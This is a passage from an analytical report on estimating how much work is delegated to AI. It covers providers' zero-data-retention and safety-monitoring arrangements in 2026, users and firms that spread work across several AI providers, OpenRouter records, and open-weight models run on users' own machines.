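Schemas, which OpenAI includes in its list of system data, could reveal more. Developers often use a schema to make a model answer in a fixed format, by listing the fields to fill in. Anthropic caches schemas for up to 24 hours after their last use. If the fields are "claim number", "decision" and "reason for refusal", it's easy to guess what the software does. But neither company describes using schemas to study delegation.

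Knowing only the volume of ZDR traffic leaves a lot of room for error. Suppose ZDR customers account for 40% of a provider's tokens, and claims handling accounts for 10% of the tokens it can study. Claims handling could then be anywhere from 6% of all its tokens, if ZDR customers do none of it, to 46%, if they do nothing else. The provider knows its customers' names, so it could narrow this range by assuming that insurers with ZDR use the model much as other insurers do. But those insurers may well have chosen ZDR because of what they use the model for.

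### How the rules changed in 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its most capable models at the time. Fable 5 was generally available, while only approved partners could use Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* said the rule applied on every platform, though on Bedrock and Google Cloud the retained data would stay with the cloud company. By default, no Anthropic employee could read the conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers could in certain cases, such as after an automated flag. A log the reviewers couldn't alter would record each access.

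Anthropic expected customers to dislike its data log requirement. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes a risk report in which the company warned of real risks to its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) instead previewed Private Safety Processing, which checks related requests together while the content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI also planned a version that would store the content itself, encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI staff would learn only the category and severity of an alert.

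OpenAI said it would start the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. By early November, its API documentation listed ZDR with Private Safety Processing among the available controls and cited an appendix of the white paper, so OpenAI seems to have done both. The documentation doesn't give the number of customers using the system.

It does contain terms that make OpenAI's offer more conditional than the August announcement suggested. After giving written notice, OpenAI can withdraw ZDR from particular customers for particular models. It may then store their content in encrypted form, with no human review unless the law requires it. OpenAI may instead keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it, if it considers this reasonably necessary to deal with a severe risk.

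On 1 September, Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). EFS lets a customer keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account and control the encryption keys (*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*). Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, under zero data retention.

Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models subject to the 30-day rule. Anthropic added Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 31 August, then Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. It extended the temporary zero-data-retention option to Fable 5.2, but only for eligible customers' internal business applications. Some companies that build products on Claude can offer the same option to their own customers, so one agreement may keep many other firms' work out of Anthropic's logs.

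EFS opened as a public beta on 23 November. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that customers must still keep 30 days of prompts and responses, which Anthropic's software scans periodically. When it finds a possible problem, the customer gets a detailed alert, and Anthropic gets an alert without access to the content. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that the cloud company runs the safeguards on Bedrock and Google-managed services. Support for Microsoft Foundry is still to come. On Anthropic's own platform, EFS covers ordinary API requests but doesn't automatically extend to uploaded files, batch results or Managed Agents, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026).

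These changes could distort a trend. Some banks may have accepted retention in June to get Fable 5 and gone back to ZDR in September. If Anthropic drew statistics from everything it stored, its count of banking work would rise in June and fall in September, even if the banks delegated the same work throughout.

### Why the companies want a window of data

Both companies argue that some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic points out that someone may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping that one gets past its safeguards. Someone with stolen credentials may send requests that look ordinary individually. Aleah Houze, who leads product policy at OpenAI, told reporters that questions in separate conversations can look worrying only when a system considers them together. In September, Anthropic reported an operation against roughly 50 organisations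 in which an AI agent passed tasks to other agents and kept information between sessions.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains something over time. This is a good reason to retain something for a while, but a weaker reason for any particular period. As Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes, Anthropic says it needs to store data for "a meaningful period of time" but doesn't argue that detection requires 30 days.

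Systems that detect misuse look for a different kind of pattern than measuring delegation requires, though the effects of both can be invisible in a single conversation. They compare requests with one another, while a system that counts tasks only has to label each request and add up the labels, so it could discard the text almost immediately.

The new systems don't produce such counts either. Abdullahi's *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* describes the EFS reports as containing harm categories, case status and the identifiers of flagged transcripts. A bank could hand every loan decision to Claude without triggering an alert. Even if there were alerts, counting them would be almost useless for estimating the number of loans.

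According to Exame, the EFS store can contain prompts, responses and the model's reasoning, but in a protected format that even the customer's staff can't read directly. So a bank that wants to count the decisions it delegates to AI needs to keep separate records.

### Could a provider count tasks without keeping the text?

A provider could do much of this with technology it already has. Anthropic's safety classifiers check ZDR traffic in real time, and the company keeps the results. A second classifier could label the kind of work in each request, add one to that category's running total and keep nothing else.

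The provider wouldn't have to label every request. With a random sample of 10,000, it could estimate the share of a task that makes up 10% of ZDR requests to within about 0.6 percentage points, leaving aside labelling mistakes. The sample would have no selection bias within that traffic. OpenAI already allows for something similar. Where it applies its encrypted form of retention, it may keep a sample of requests, as well as flagged content, for automated safety review.

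Agents make counting harder because one long job involves many requests. To count the job once, the provider would need to link those requests, which means keeping some information about each one until the job ends. The job could take hours, but probably not 30 days.

A provider that discards the text also can't correct its labels later. Anthropic could measure the effect of changing its classifier because it still had the conversations. Without them, a provider would have to run the old and new classifiers side by side on live traffic for a few weeks, and no one could reread the requests to check which was more accurate.

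Totals can also reveal a customer's confidential data. If one bank sends most of the mortgage decisions that pass through an API, the total for mortgage decisions is close to that bank's own figure. The provider would have to suppress such totals or make them less precise, much as Anthropic already drops small groups from its Economic Index.

All this assumes the provider's software can read the request. Metz reports that OpenAI is testing private inference, which would hide prompts and responses from the company even while its models process them. A counting program would then have to run inside the protected system. Tetali, who heads OpenAI's Private Stack team, discusses the relevant tools in *Improving Safety with Privacy*. Confidential computing uses hardware to shield data while a program works on it, and remote attestation lets an outsider verify which program is running. With both,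 a bank might be able to confirm that the counting program releases only totals. The bank would need to check again whenever the program changed, and Tetali includes software updates among the challenges of such systems.

### What contracts, law and customers would allow

Anthropic promises its ZDR customers that it won't store their prompts or responses after it returns an answer. That promise alone doesn't seem to rule out counting tasks, since a total is neither a prompt nor a response. But Anthropic says it keeps classifier results under ZDR to enforce its usage policy, and economic research is a different purpose. The EFS terms look stricter. Abdullahi says they limit the use of customer data to automated safety monitoring, so Anthropic would probably have to change them before it could count tasks.

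Privacy law adds another condition when prompts contain personal data. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that processes personal data for a customer must generally follow that customer's instructions. A bank that asks a model to assess loans hasn't clearly instructed the provider to use the data for economic research. The regulation is fairly permissive about reusing data for statistical purposes, but the provider would still need the bank's permission or a legal basis of its own. This applies even if the resulting statistics are truly anonymous and fall outside the regulation, because producing them involves processing personal data. In American healthcare, a contractor may remove identifying details from patient records for its own use only if its agreement with the hospital allows it.

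In practice, how much enterprise traffic a provider can keep depends largely on what customers will agree to. Their objections to Anthropic's June rule were mostly about who would hold and read their data. If Anthropic stored it, they would have another "trusted data vendor" and would have to notify their own customers and update contracts. Many must also follow rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug safety reports. They generally accepted the case for monitoring, but wanted their own staff to review anything flagged.

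A total avoids most of these problems, since nobody outside the bank would hold or read its files. The bank might still object that the share of its credit decisions made by AI is commercially sensitive, or worry that regulators and unions would ask about it. Counting only the customers who volunteered would bring back the selection bias the provider was trying to remove. A standard contract term with strong limits on publication would work better, but the customers with the most bargaining power would be the most likely to negotiate out of it.

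### How much traffic is missing

Anthropic's and OpenAI's descriptions of these arrangements don't give the share of each company's traffic that is under zero data retention (ZDR). Figures exist for Anthropic's sales through cloud companies, but they measure revenue rather than traffic.

About $2.16 billion of Anthropic's 2025 sales, or 47% of its revenue, went through Amazon and Google, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). The share was 11% in 2023 and 32% in 2024, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese account of the same prospectus. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports 48% for the first half of 2026, a figure that also includes Microsoft.

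The cloud companies' share of Anthropic's revenue depends on which revenue is counted. Anthropic's 2025 revenue included $789 million from subscriptions and about $3.8 billion from customers who paid by usage. If all cloud sales were usage-based, they made up about 57% of usage-based revenue. Anthropic's revenue figures also include the cloud companies' cut, which Reuters estimates at $351 million. Without that cut, cloud sales would be about 43% of total revenue.

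These figures don't measure the share of work that Anthropic can't see. A dollar buys different amounts of work from different models, and the 2026 figure includes Microsoft Foundry, where Anthropic processes the requests itself. The cloud figures also leave out direct customers with ZDR, whose traffic is missing from Anthropic's logs.

Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in 2025, but the share from direct sales fell from 68% to 53%, so direct sales grew only about ninefold. If work grew in line with revenue, a trend based only on Anthropic's direct customers would have missed a good part of the growth. The share from cloud sales has barely changed since, so this error may now be smaller.

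龙 reports that two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and that most of its large customers have no long-term contract. If one of those two had moved from Anthropic's API to Bedrock, Anthropic could have suddenly lost sight of a large amount of work, even if everyone was delegating as much as before.

### Why these customers are unlikely to resemble the rest

Customers under ZDR are a selected group. According to Anthropic's *Zero data retention*, even a company on the standard Enterprise plan needs separate approval to use ZDR with Claude Code. The firms that helped design EFS included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every American bank that regulators consider globally systemically important. Their involvement suggests which customers care most about retention, though Help Net Security points out that they were a self-selected group of large buyers and so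 can't show what the whole market wants.

These firms may delegate more than others because they have the money to build AI into their own software, where use tends to be more automated than in a chat app. Or they may delegate less, because a doctor, lawyer or bank officer often has to take responsibility for the result. The provider can't tell from the traffic it sees which effect is larger.

The kind of work probably also differs between the traffic a provider keeps and the traffic it doesn't, even within a single firm. OpenAI lets customers apply ZDR to individual projects, and Anthropic can enable it separately for each organisation within a company. An insurer could use ZDR for claims and default terms for marketing. The provider would have plenty of data about that insurer but could know almost nothing about how it decides claims.

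## Account for work spread across several providers

An insurer that keeps its claims out of one provider's logs may also send some of them to another developer's model. The first provider can't count those, whatever its contracts allow, because it never receives the requests. Adding up all the providers' reports is a hard way to fill this gap. Many people and firms use several AI providers (multi-homing), and some pass a single piece of work from one to the next, so the total may count the same user or work more than once.

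### How one customer ends up in several logs

Some people choose an assistant by task. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American AI users in June 2026 and asked which assistant they mainly used for each of six kinds of task. About 43% named more than one assistant. Claude was the main assistant for 7% of users overall, but for 33% of those who used AI for coding, close to ChatGPT's 39%.

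Some people use several models in stages for one task, perhaps asking ChatGPT for ideas and then having Claude polish the text. Firms often license several models. JPMorgan built a portal for more than 200,000 employees so that it could switch between outside models (Costa, *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*, 2026). Morgan Stanley chose to work closely with OpenAI alone.

Software can also choose which provider handles a task. Harvey, which sells an AI system to lawyers, at first used only OpenAI's models. In 2025 it added Anthropic's and Google's, after tests in which Google's Gemini was best at drafting and OpenAI's o3 was best at pre-trial analysis. Harvey now divides its tasks among the three companies. OpenAI's logs could therefore have shown a fall in legal drafting that year even if Harvey's customers were delegating more of it.

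### How many services a person uses

Anyone with accounts at three providers appears in three user counts. Removing the duplicates is simple if we know how many services the average user has:

people = sum of all providers' users ÷ average number of services per user

Suppose the providers' user counts add up to 240 million. If each person uses 2.4 services on average, the providers have 100 million distinct users, but if the average is 1.2, they have 200 million. Data on Americans from 2026 support both averages.

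The higher figure comes from a February survey. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that 44% of adults ever use ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot, 14% Meta AI, 8% Grok, 6% Claude and 3% Character.ai. These shares add up to 116%, but only 49% of adults use any chatbot, according to Pew's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026), so chatbot users use an average of about 2.4 each (116 ÷ 49). The list leaves out services such as DeepSeek and Perplexity, so the true average may be a little higher.

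The lower average comes from phone data in Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026). In the second quarter, 86% of users used one chatbot app, 11% used two, and 3% used three or more. If we count the last group as using exactly three, the average is about 1.2 (0.86 + 0.22 + 0.09).

Most of the difference probably comes from what counts as use. Someone who talks to ChatGPT every day and has asked Gemini two questions since Christmas can tell Pew that they use both. Apptopia counts an app only if the person opened it at least five times in a month, and it says that counting a single opening gives a wider spread. It also counts only mobile apps, so a person with ChatGPT on their phone and Copilot on their office computer is recorded as using one service. Light use is common. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) reports that only about half of the chatbot users in its survey use one every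 day.

AI companies tend to publish weekly or monthly active users, which neither definition matches. Zou's question about the past month is closer and gives an average of 2.9. That is higher than Pew's figure despite the shorter period, which suggests that the sample is unusual. Zou recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays its members to take part in studies. The survey weights correct for age and education but can't correct for how much time these people spend trying things online.

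The same weakness is more severe in two other surveys. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) recruited respondents mainly from online technology communities and had complete data on this question from 170 people. In the questionnaire for *LLMartini* (2025), a tool for using several models together, 72% of respondents used a language model more than five times a day.

| Source | Who | What counts as use | Services per user | Share with two or more |
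|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apptopia | US chatbot app users | opening the app five times in a month | 1.2 | 14% |
| Pew Research Center | US adults who use chatbots | ever using it | 2.4 | not given |
| Awan and colleagues | members of technology communities | use in the past six months | 2.8 | 82% |
| Zou | US AI users on a paid panel | use in the past month | 2.9 | about 80% have tried a second |
| *LLMartini* | frequent users | using models concurrently | not given | 93% |

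None of these figures measures how people divide their work, since someone with three assistants may give one of them nearly everything. Some people also use more than one assistant for the same kind of task. In a consumer survey reported in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits*, 66% of respondents used ChatGPT to manage their finances and 54% used Gemini, so at least 20% used both. Zou's 43% leaves out anyone who uses several assistants for the same kind of task but names ChatGPT as their main assistant for everything.

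Apptopia also tested whether a second chatbot app takes time away from the first, by comparing use of the first app in the 30 days before and after people downloaded the second. In three of the four pairs, people spent more time in their old app after the download. The exception was ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude. Their time in ChatGPT fell by 13.5%, and they averaged 24.9 minutes in ChatGPT and 26.1 minutes in Claude on days when they used each app. OpenAI would see a modest decline in these people's activity in its logs, but not that they were using Claude about as much as ChatGPT.

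### One task in two logs

The same task can also appear in two providers' logs. Costa gives the example, with made-up success rates, of a firm that uses AI to resolve support tickets. It sends every ticket to a cheap OpenAI model, which resolves 45% of them, and passes the failures to a Claude model, which resolves 75% of those. With 1,000 tickets, OpenAI logs 1,000 and Anthropic logs 550. Adding the logs gives 1,550 tickets, but AI resolved only about 860.

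If nobody can match tickets between the two logs, the number of different tickets could be anywhere from 1,000, the size of the larger log, to 1,550, the sum of both. Even the lower figure includes tickets that a model tried and failed to resolve. A provider's own count is therefore a safe minimum for delegated work only if its customers use the answers, and OpenAI's log may not show that 550 of its tickets went on to Claude.

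A provider may also misjudge how much a person delegated when that person moves work from one model to another. In *One Is Not Enough* (Pyo, Lee and colleagues, 2026), ten people kept a diary of their AI use for four days and then gave interviews. Five of them assigned different stages of a task to different models. One, a software developer, brainstormed a statement of purpose with ChatGPT, then gave the resulting essay to Claude for polishing.

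Anthropic would see a user who brings a draft and asks for better wording. Its classifier could easily label the request as augmentation, because the draft looks like the user's own work. But ChatGPT had supplied at least some of the ideas and text, and the two AI systems together may have done most of the writing. OpenAI would see the ideas and the draft, but not the later edits to the wording.

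People can also move checking between models. Another participant, a designer, pasted ChatGPT's answers into Gemini and asked it to find supporting evidence, then asked ChatGPT whether that evidence was correct. She had delegated both the research and much of the checking, though she still decided what to check. In ChatGPT's log, she looks like someone who has done some research and wants to discuss it.

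It is hard to say how common any of this is. Pyo and colleagues recruited ten people aged 23 to 29 who already used at least two services, and six were graduate students. Even in this group, four people sometimes stayed with a familiar model because explaining their situation to another was too much trouble. A provider could learn more by asking a random sample of its users where the text they pasted came from. Anthropic already links survey answers to sessions, so it could add this question fairly easily.

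### What firms buy

Large firms seem to spread their work across more providers than individuals do, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Costa cites a January 2026 survey of 100 executives from the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies. Of those executives, 81% said their company used three or more model families, up from 68% in mid-2025. Costa's abstract describes this as 81% of Global 2000 enterprises running three or more. The survey also counted models that companies were only testing, and with 100 respondents the margin of error would be about eight percentage points even in a random sample.

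Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the venture capital firm that published the survey, invests in OpenAI. Menlo Ventures, which publishes the other surveys that Costa relies on most, invests in Anthropic. Costa points out both conflicts and compares the surveys with other data.

Figures for individual developers allow a more cautious estimate. In the a16z survey, 78% of companies had OpenAI's models in production and 44% had Anthropic's, so at least 22% had both. Costa also cites an independent panel of roughly 1,000 companies, in which about 85% used OpenAI and 55% used Anthropic, so at least about 40% used both.

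Costa expects this to last because firms add providers more often than they replace them. Menlo found that only 11% of teams changed providers in a year, and a16z found that the share of firms with three or more model families rose. These figures describe different firms, but the explanation is plausible. If it's right, a provider could keep every customer and still see a shrinking share of what those customers delegate.

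Card payments show what firms buy. Ramp, which provides company cards and pays bills, has records from more than 70,000 American businesses. Its data include purchases that managers may not know about. At one company, employees' cards carried $120,000 a year of AI spending that didn't appear on any provider's dashboard. Costa says the payments show that the most sophisticated buyers avoid depending on one vendor, but doesn't give the share of businesses that pay two or more. The records leave out free accounts, and Ramp's customers aren't a random sample of firms.

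A firm may not know its own total AI use either. Some firms send their API requests through a gateway, a program that records each request regardless of which developer's model answers it. The gateway doesn't record use through subscriptions such as ChatGPT Enterprise or through anything employees buy for themselves. Anthropic's customer analytics also leave out Claude Code use that runs through Amazon Bedrock, so the firm has to look for that use in Amazon's cost data.

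### What market shares can correct

A provider that knew its share of all AI work could estimate the total by dividing its own count by that share. Many market shares have been published, but they measure different things.

By Pew's figures, about 90% of American chatbot users (44 of every 49) use ChatGPT at least sometimes. In Zou's survey, it is the main assistant for 58%. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) gives it roughly 53% of worldwide visits to generative AI websites in May 2026, and Fortune (2026) reports an Apptopia estimate of 45.3% of the app market early that year. OpenAI may therefore serve nearly all American chatbot users but see only around half of their chatbot use.

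Shares also vary by task. Suppose Anthropic counts a million coding tasks from consumers. Dividing by its 7% share of all users gives a total of about 14 million, while dividing by its 33% share of coding gives about 3 million. The second estimate is much better, although it still assumes that people who mainly code with Claude give it as many tasks as others give ChatGPT.

Market shares are more useful for correcting a trend. Fortune reports that ChatGPT's share of the app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3%. If OpenAI's count of some task had stayed flat over that period, and its share of the task had fallen in the same proportion, the total across all providers would have grown by about 53%. Similarweb found a similar fall in ChatGPT's share of web visits, from about 76% in June 2025 to 53% in May 2026. But an agent that works for three hours may need only one visit, and software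 that calls an API needs none, so these shares could miss much of the most heavily delegated work.

Scaling up also assumes that people delegate the same way whichever provider they use. In Zou's survey, the average age was 33 for people who mainly use Claude, 38 for ChatGPT and 42 for Gemini. The OECD found in web traffic data that older people are much more likely to use Microsoft Copilot, perhaps partly because employers pay for it. A 55-year-old accountant using Copilot may delegate more or less work than a 30-year-old accountant using Claude, and Anthropic can't tell which from its own logs.

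Repeated surveys can at least track which services are gaining users. The research institute Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos asked a representative panel of American adults three times in March and April 2026 which AI services they had used in the past week. Claude was the only service with a statistically significant rise, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.045 on a one-sided test). One such result can easily arise by chance when several services are tested at once.

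### What OpenRouter's records add

OpenRouter sells access to more than 400 models through a single interface, so its records show when one account uses models from several developers. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) used its data on 380 trillion tokens from January 2024 to April 2026 in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*. The data include the number of requests, the tokens and the cost for each account, model and day.

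Researchers who study OpenRouter's data don't have the text of the prompts. According to *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), OpenRouter labels the topics of only about 0.25% of prompts, from customers who agree to this in return for a discount. The labels are based on at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, and the study sorts them into categories such as programming, translation and roleplay. These are too broad to pick out insurance claims and don't show whether a person checks the result. Borri and colleagues can identify requests in which the model calls an outside tool, which rose from almost none of the tokens in 2024 to about half. That suggests people are handing over longer jobs, but it doesn't show how much they still decide themselves.

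The data show multi-homing directly. Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found it common among apps on OpenRouter. Borri and colleagues report that 36% of applications used at least two models in April 2026, down slightly from January 2025. They also report that 60% of accounts had used at least two models at some point, and 32% did so on a typical day of use.

They also write that 70% of accounts use at least two providers. "Provider" here almost certainly means a company that hosts models, since OpenRouter passes each request to a host and several hosts may offer the same model. It can't mean a developer, because anyone who uses two developers' models uses at least two models, and only 60% of accounts do that. The share of accounts that use two developers' models is at most 60% and could be lower, since two versions of Claude count as two models.

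Even on OpenRouter, the median account sent 93% of its tokens to a single model. The median account was active on only three days, so some of the switching between models is probably people trying them out.

OpenRouter's customers are a selected group too. Firms that want to switch between models have more reason to use it than firms happy with one developer, which can buy from that developer directly, so we expect more multi-homing there than elsewhere. But OpenRouter's data also misses some multi-homing, because a programmer with an account may have a ChatGPT subscription as well. Aubakirova and colleagues, who work for OpenRouter and a16z, call the data representative. Borri and colleagues think developers and sophisticated users are probably over-represented, which seems much more likely. Open-weight models, for example, made up 48% of OpenRouter's tokens in April 2026 but only 15% of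 the spending.

Borri and colleagues estimate that OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's tokens. At that coverage, and with the same 0.05 correlation as before, Meng's formula gives an effective sample size of only about eight for estimating how people use AI worldwide.

The records are more useful for following accounts over time. Of the accounts that started using Anthropic's models through OpenRouter, about 13% were still using them in the twelfth week. With these data, a researcher can check whether the others stopped using AI or moved to another developer's model, whereas a developer that loses a direct customer sees only that the requests have stopped.

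## Account for open-weight models run on the user's own machines

When a customer's requests stop, the customer may have started running an open-weight model on its own computers. Several indirect methods can estimate how much work runs this way, but none of them counts tasks.

### What happens when a model runs privately

An open-weight model comes as a file of parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Many developers publish theirs on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. If an insurer downloads one of these files, Hugging Face records the download, but the insurer can then run the model on its own computer without a network connection. A free program such as Ollama loads the parameters into memory, reads a claim and produces an answer. The insurer can also copy the file to a hundred other machines without telling anybody. *Silent Brothers*, from SentinelLABS, the research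 arm of the security company SentinelOne, describes such models as software that people can copy, alter and build into systems that "the releasing lab will never observe".

The insurer can still keep its own records. If it runs Ollama on a server rented from Amazon, Amazon knows how long the server ran but doesn't receive the claims as requests to an AI service.

A firm can also use an open-weight model without running it, because many companies host these models and sell access to them, much as OpenAI sells access to its own. If an insurer sends its claims to a host that runs Alibaba's Qwen, Alibaba doesn't see them, but the host processes every claim and can log it if the contract allows. A survey that finds a firm "uses open models" therefore doesn't show whether anyone outside the firm could count the work it delegates to them.

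### What downloads count

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models. In February 2026, Hugging Face recorded 153.6 million downloads of Qwen models and 71.2 million of models from eight other major developers, or about 8 million a day in total. But any request for a model's file counts as a download. If a software company's testing system fetches the same model every time a programmer changes some code, it adds a download each time, even though nobody has given the model any work.

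In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) used Hugging Face's internal records to count at most one download per user per day, and they left out models with fewer than 200 downloads. Old models still had suspiciously high counts, partly because vLLM, a program for running models on servers, automatically downloads a small model called OPT-125M for its tests. For some analyses, Longpre and colleagues therefore counted a download only if the model was less than a year old.

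Their 851,000 models had 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. Lambert and Brand report almost as many, 2.04 billion, for 1,500 models between November 2023 and March 2026. Elsewhere in their report, they put the total at over 3 billion. Lambert and Brand's period includes some months of very fast growth, but they also count repeat downloads.

Download counts can also greatly understate use. A bank may download a model once and serve it to 50,000 employees from an internal copy. Cloud companies keep copies too, and some users get their models from other sites, such as ModelScope or Ollama's library. There is no reason to expect these omissions to cancel out the repeat downloads.

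The type of file is more informative. Among models created in the last year of Longpre and colleagues' data, the account with the largest share of downloads (16.4%) was lmstudio-community, which repackages other developers' models for LM Studio, a desktop program. People who download those files probably plan to run them on their own computers. However, *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of 66,909 models, found that downloads and likes, Hugging Face's two public measures of popularity, show contrasting patterns for quantized models like these, which are compressed to fit on smaller machines.

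### What internet scans find

Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Some common ways of installing it open it to the internet, often without a password, and anyone can then find it by trying addresses. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, searched for these servers this way every day for a year from February 2025. They found 13,254 servers on an average day and 16,059 on the last day, 53% more than on the first.

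The Hacker News (2026) reported a much larger figure of 175,000 Ollama hosts in 130 countries, from a scan by SentinelLABS and Censys, a company that maps the internet. That total includes every host that appeared over 293 days, and 36% of them appeared only once. Xu and colleagues have a similar cumulative total of 152,137, more than nine times their count for the last day. They also count addresses rather than machines, so a home computer whose address changes every week could appear as dozens of servers.

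A server that answers a scan may not be in use. Xu and colleagues asked each server which models it had, but didn't send it any prompts or see anyone else's. By January 2026, around 6,400 servers a day, or roughly two in five, listed a model called smollm2:135m, a 271-megabyte file that is too small for most office work. This suggests that many owners install Ollama from the same recipe and then leave it alone. SentinelLABS found a smaller group that seems more likely to be in use, about 5,000 hosts that were reachable 87% of the time on average and had models running.

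The scans miss machines behind a home router or a company firewall, where a careful insurer would put a model that reads claims. They therefore over-represent people who are experimenting or who left a machine exposed by mistake. They also skew towards rented servers. Among the addresses whose names gave some clue to their owner, 57% belonged to cloud and hosting companies and 15% to home internet connections.

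### What routers, surveys and hardware sales add

OpenRouter's records show which open-weight models people rent, but these may differ from the ones they run on their own machines. Lambert and Brand say that all the available usage data correlate strongly with downloads. Downloads and OpenRouter usage both show Chinese models overtaking American ones in 2025, but they rank developers differently. Qwen had by far the most downloads, while DeepSeek and Xiaomi supplied most of the open-weight tokens on OpenRouter in January 2026. Meta's Llama models had disappeared from OpenRouter's monthly top ten, despite 476 million total downloads by March. Small models are easy to run at home and large ones are easier to rent, so people who run their own models probably also delegate different tasks from people who rent them.

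Survey respondents can say what they use the model for, which neither downloads nor scans reveal. But a firm's managers may not know that an analyst runs a model on her laptop, and a survey of developers oversamples the people most likely to try it. The question also has to be specific. "Did a model on your own equipment process any claims last month, and how many?" would be much more useful than "Do you use open-source AI?"

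Hardware sales could in principle set an upper limit on estimates of local use, because a model needs enough memory to run. The best local model in *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) ran on an Apple computer with 128 gigabytes of memory, so a count of such machines would show at most how many people could run it that way. But people also buy these computers to edit video, and much smaller models run on ordinary laptops, so the limit would be too high to rule out much.

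### From 16,059 servers to a number of tasks

To estimate the number of tasks from a server count, we have to assume how many Ollama machines exist for each one the scan finds, how many of them people use on a given day, and how many tasks each machine in use performs.

| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Servers found on 13 February 2026 | 16,059 | 16,059 |
| Ollama machines for each server found | 10 | 1,000 |
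| Share in use that day | 10% | 50% |
| Tasks per machine in use | 5 | 100 |
| **Tasks per day** | **about 80,000** | **about 800 million** |

Only the first row is data. The low case describes hobbyists who ask a few questions now and then. The high case describes 16 million machines, many of which sort documents automatically. Neither case seems absurd, but the high figure is 10,000 times the low one. The high figure also leaves out LM Studio, vLLM and every other program that runs models, so it isn't a maximum. The calculation covers the whole world and all kinds of work, so it can't give the delegated share for any particular place or kind of work.

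The largest uncertainty is the number of hidden machines, which contributes a factor of 100. Surveying a random sample of firms and households about whether they have such a program installed could greatly reduce this uncertainty. More scans wouldn't help, because they would miss the same machines.

### Hosted services probably still carry most use

Even the high figure of 800 million tasks a day is small compared with hosted AI. If each task uses 2,000 tokens, that comes to 48 trillion tokens a month. Borri and colleagues estimate that the world uses 5 to 7 quadrillion tokens a month, based on the 3.2 quadrillion that Google says it processes and an allowance for other providers. Local use through Ollama would then be less than 1% of the total.

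Saad-Falcon and colleagues also write that data centres process most queries, though they cite this rather than measure it. Their tests help explain why this would be true. Running the same models, Nvidia's B200 chip gave 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt as Apple's M4 Max. A data centre can also spread energy use across many customers' requests, which someone with a single laptop can't do. Processing 64 requests together gave a data-centre chip 11 to 20 times as much accuracy per unit of energy as processing one at a time.

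This is fairly good evidence about people's own computers, but much weaker evidence about firms. A company that runs models in its own data centre can process requests in batches, as a host does. Fewer than 20,000 servers across all firms, each handling 1,000 tokens a second around the clock, would match the high estimate for Ollama. Firms have no obvious reason to report how many such servers they have. Comparing tokens also understates the local share of tasks if hosted models do more of the long agent jobs.

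### Which work is likely to be local

Confidential work is the most obvious candidate for models run on the user's own machines. Hospitals and other customers who value zero data retention have the most reason to run models themselves, because then no outside company handles their data.

High volume is a less reliable sign. A firm that owns a server pays little extra for each additional document, but it still pays for the server when the machine is idle. Owning therefore makes more sense for a steady stream of invoices than for a rush of claims after a storm, which favours renting.

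The work also has to be easy enough for a model that runs on the user's own machine. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested more than 20 local models on about a million queries, half of them real prompts to ChatGPT and nearly all the rest reasoning questions. The best single model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, succeeded on 71.3%, compared with 23.2% for the best local model of 2023. Qwen3-4B, which is small enough to run on many laptops, succeeded on about half.

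The study's headline figure of 88.7% depends on always picking the best model for each query, which no user could do in advance. For the ChatGPT prompts, a local model's answer counted as a success if another AI model rated it at least as good as the answer from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. The result therefore doesn't show that a laptop can replace the best closed systems. The main test also used single questions, while the most heavily delegated work tends to take many steps.

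Still, a firm only needs a model that can do a particular job, such as pulling the date and amount out of an invoice, and it can test a local model on that job before relying on it. Local models could therefore do a large share of one kind of work even if they process a tiny share of the world's tokens.

### How far the capability gap limits it

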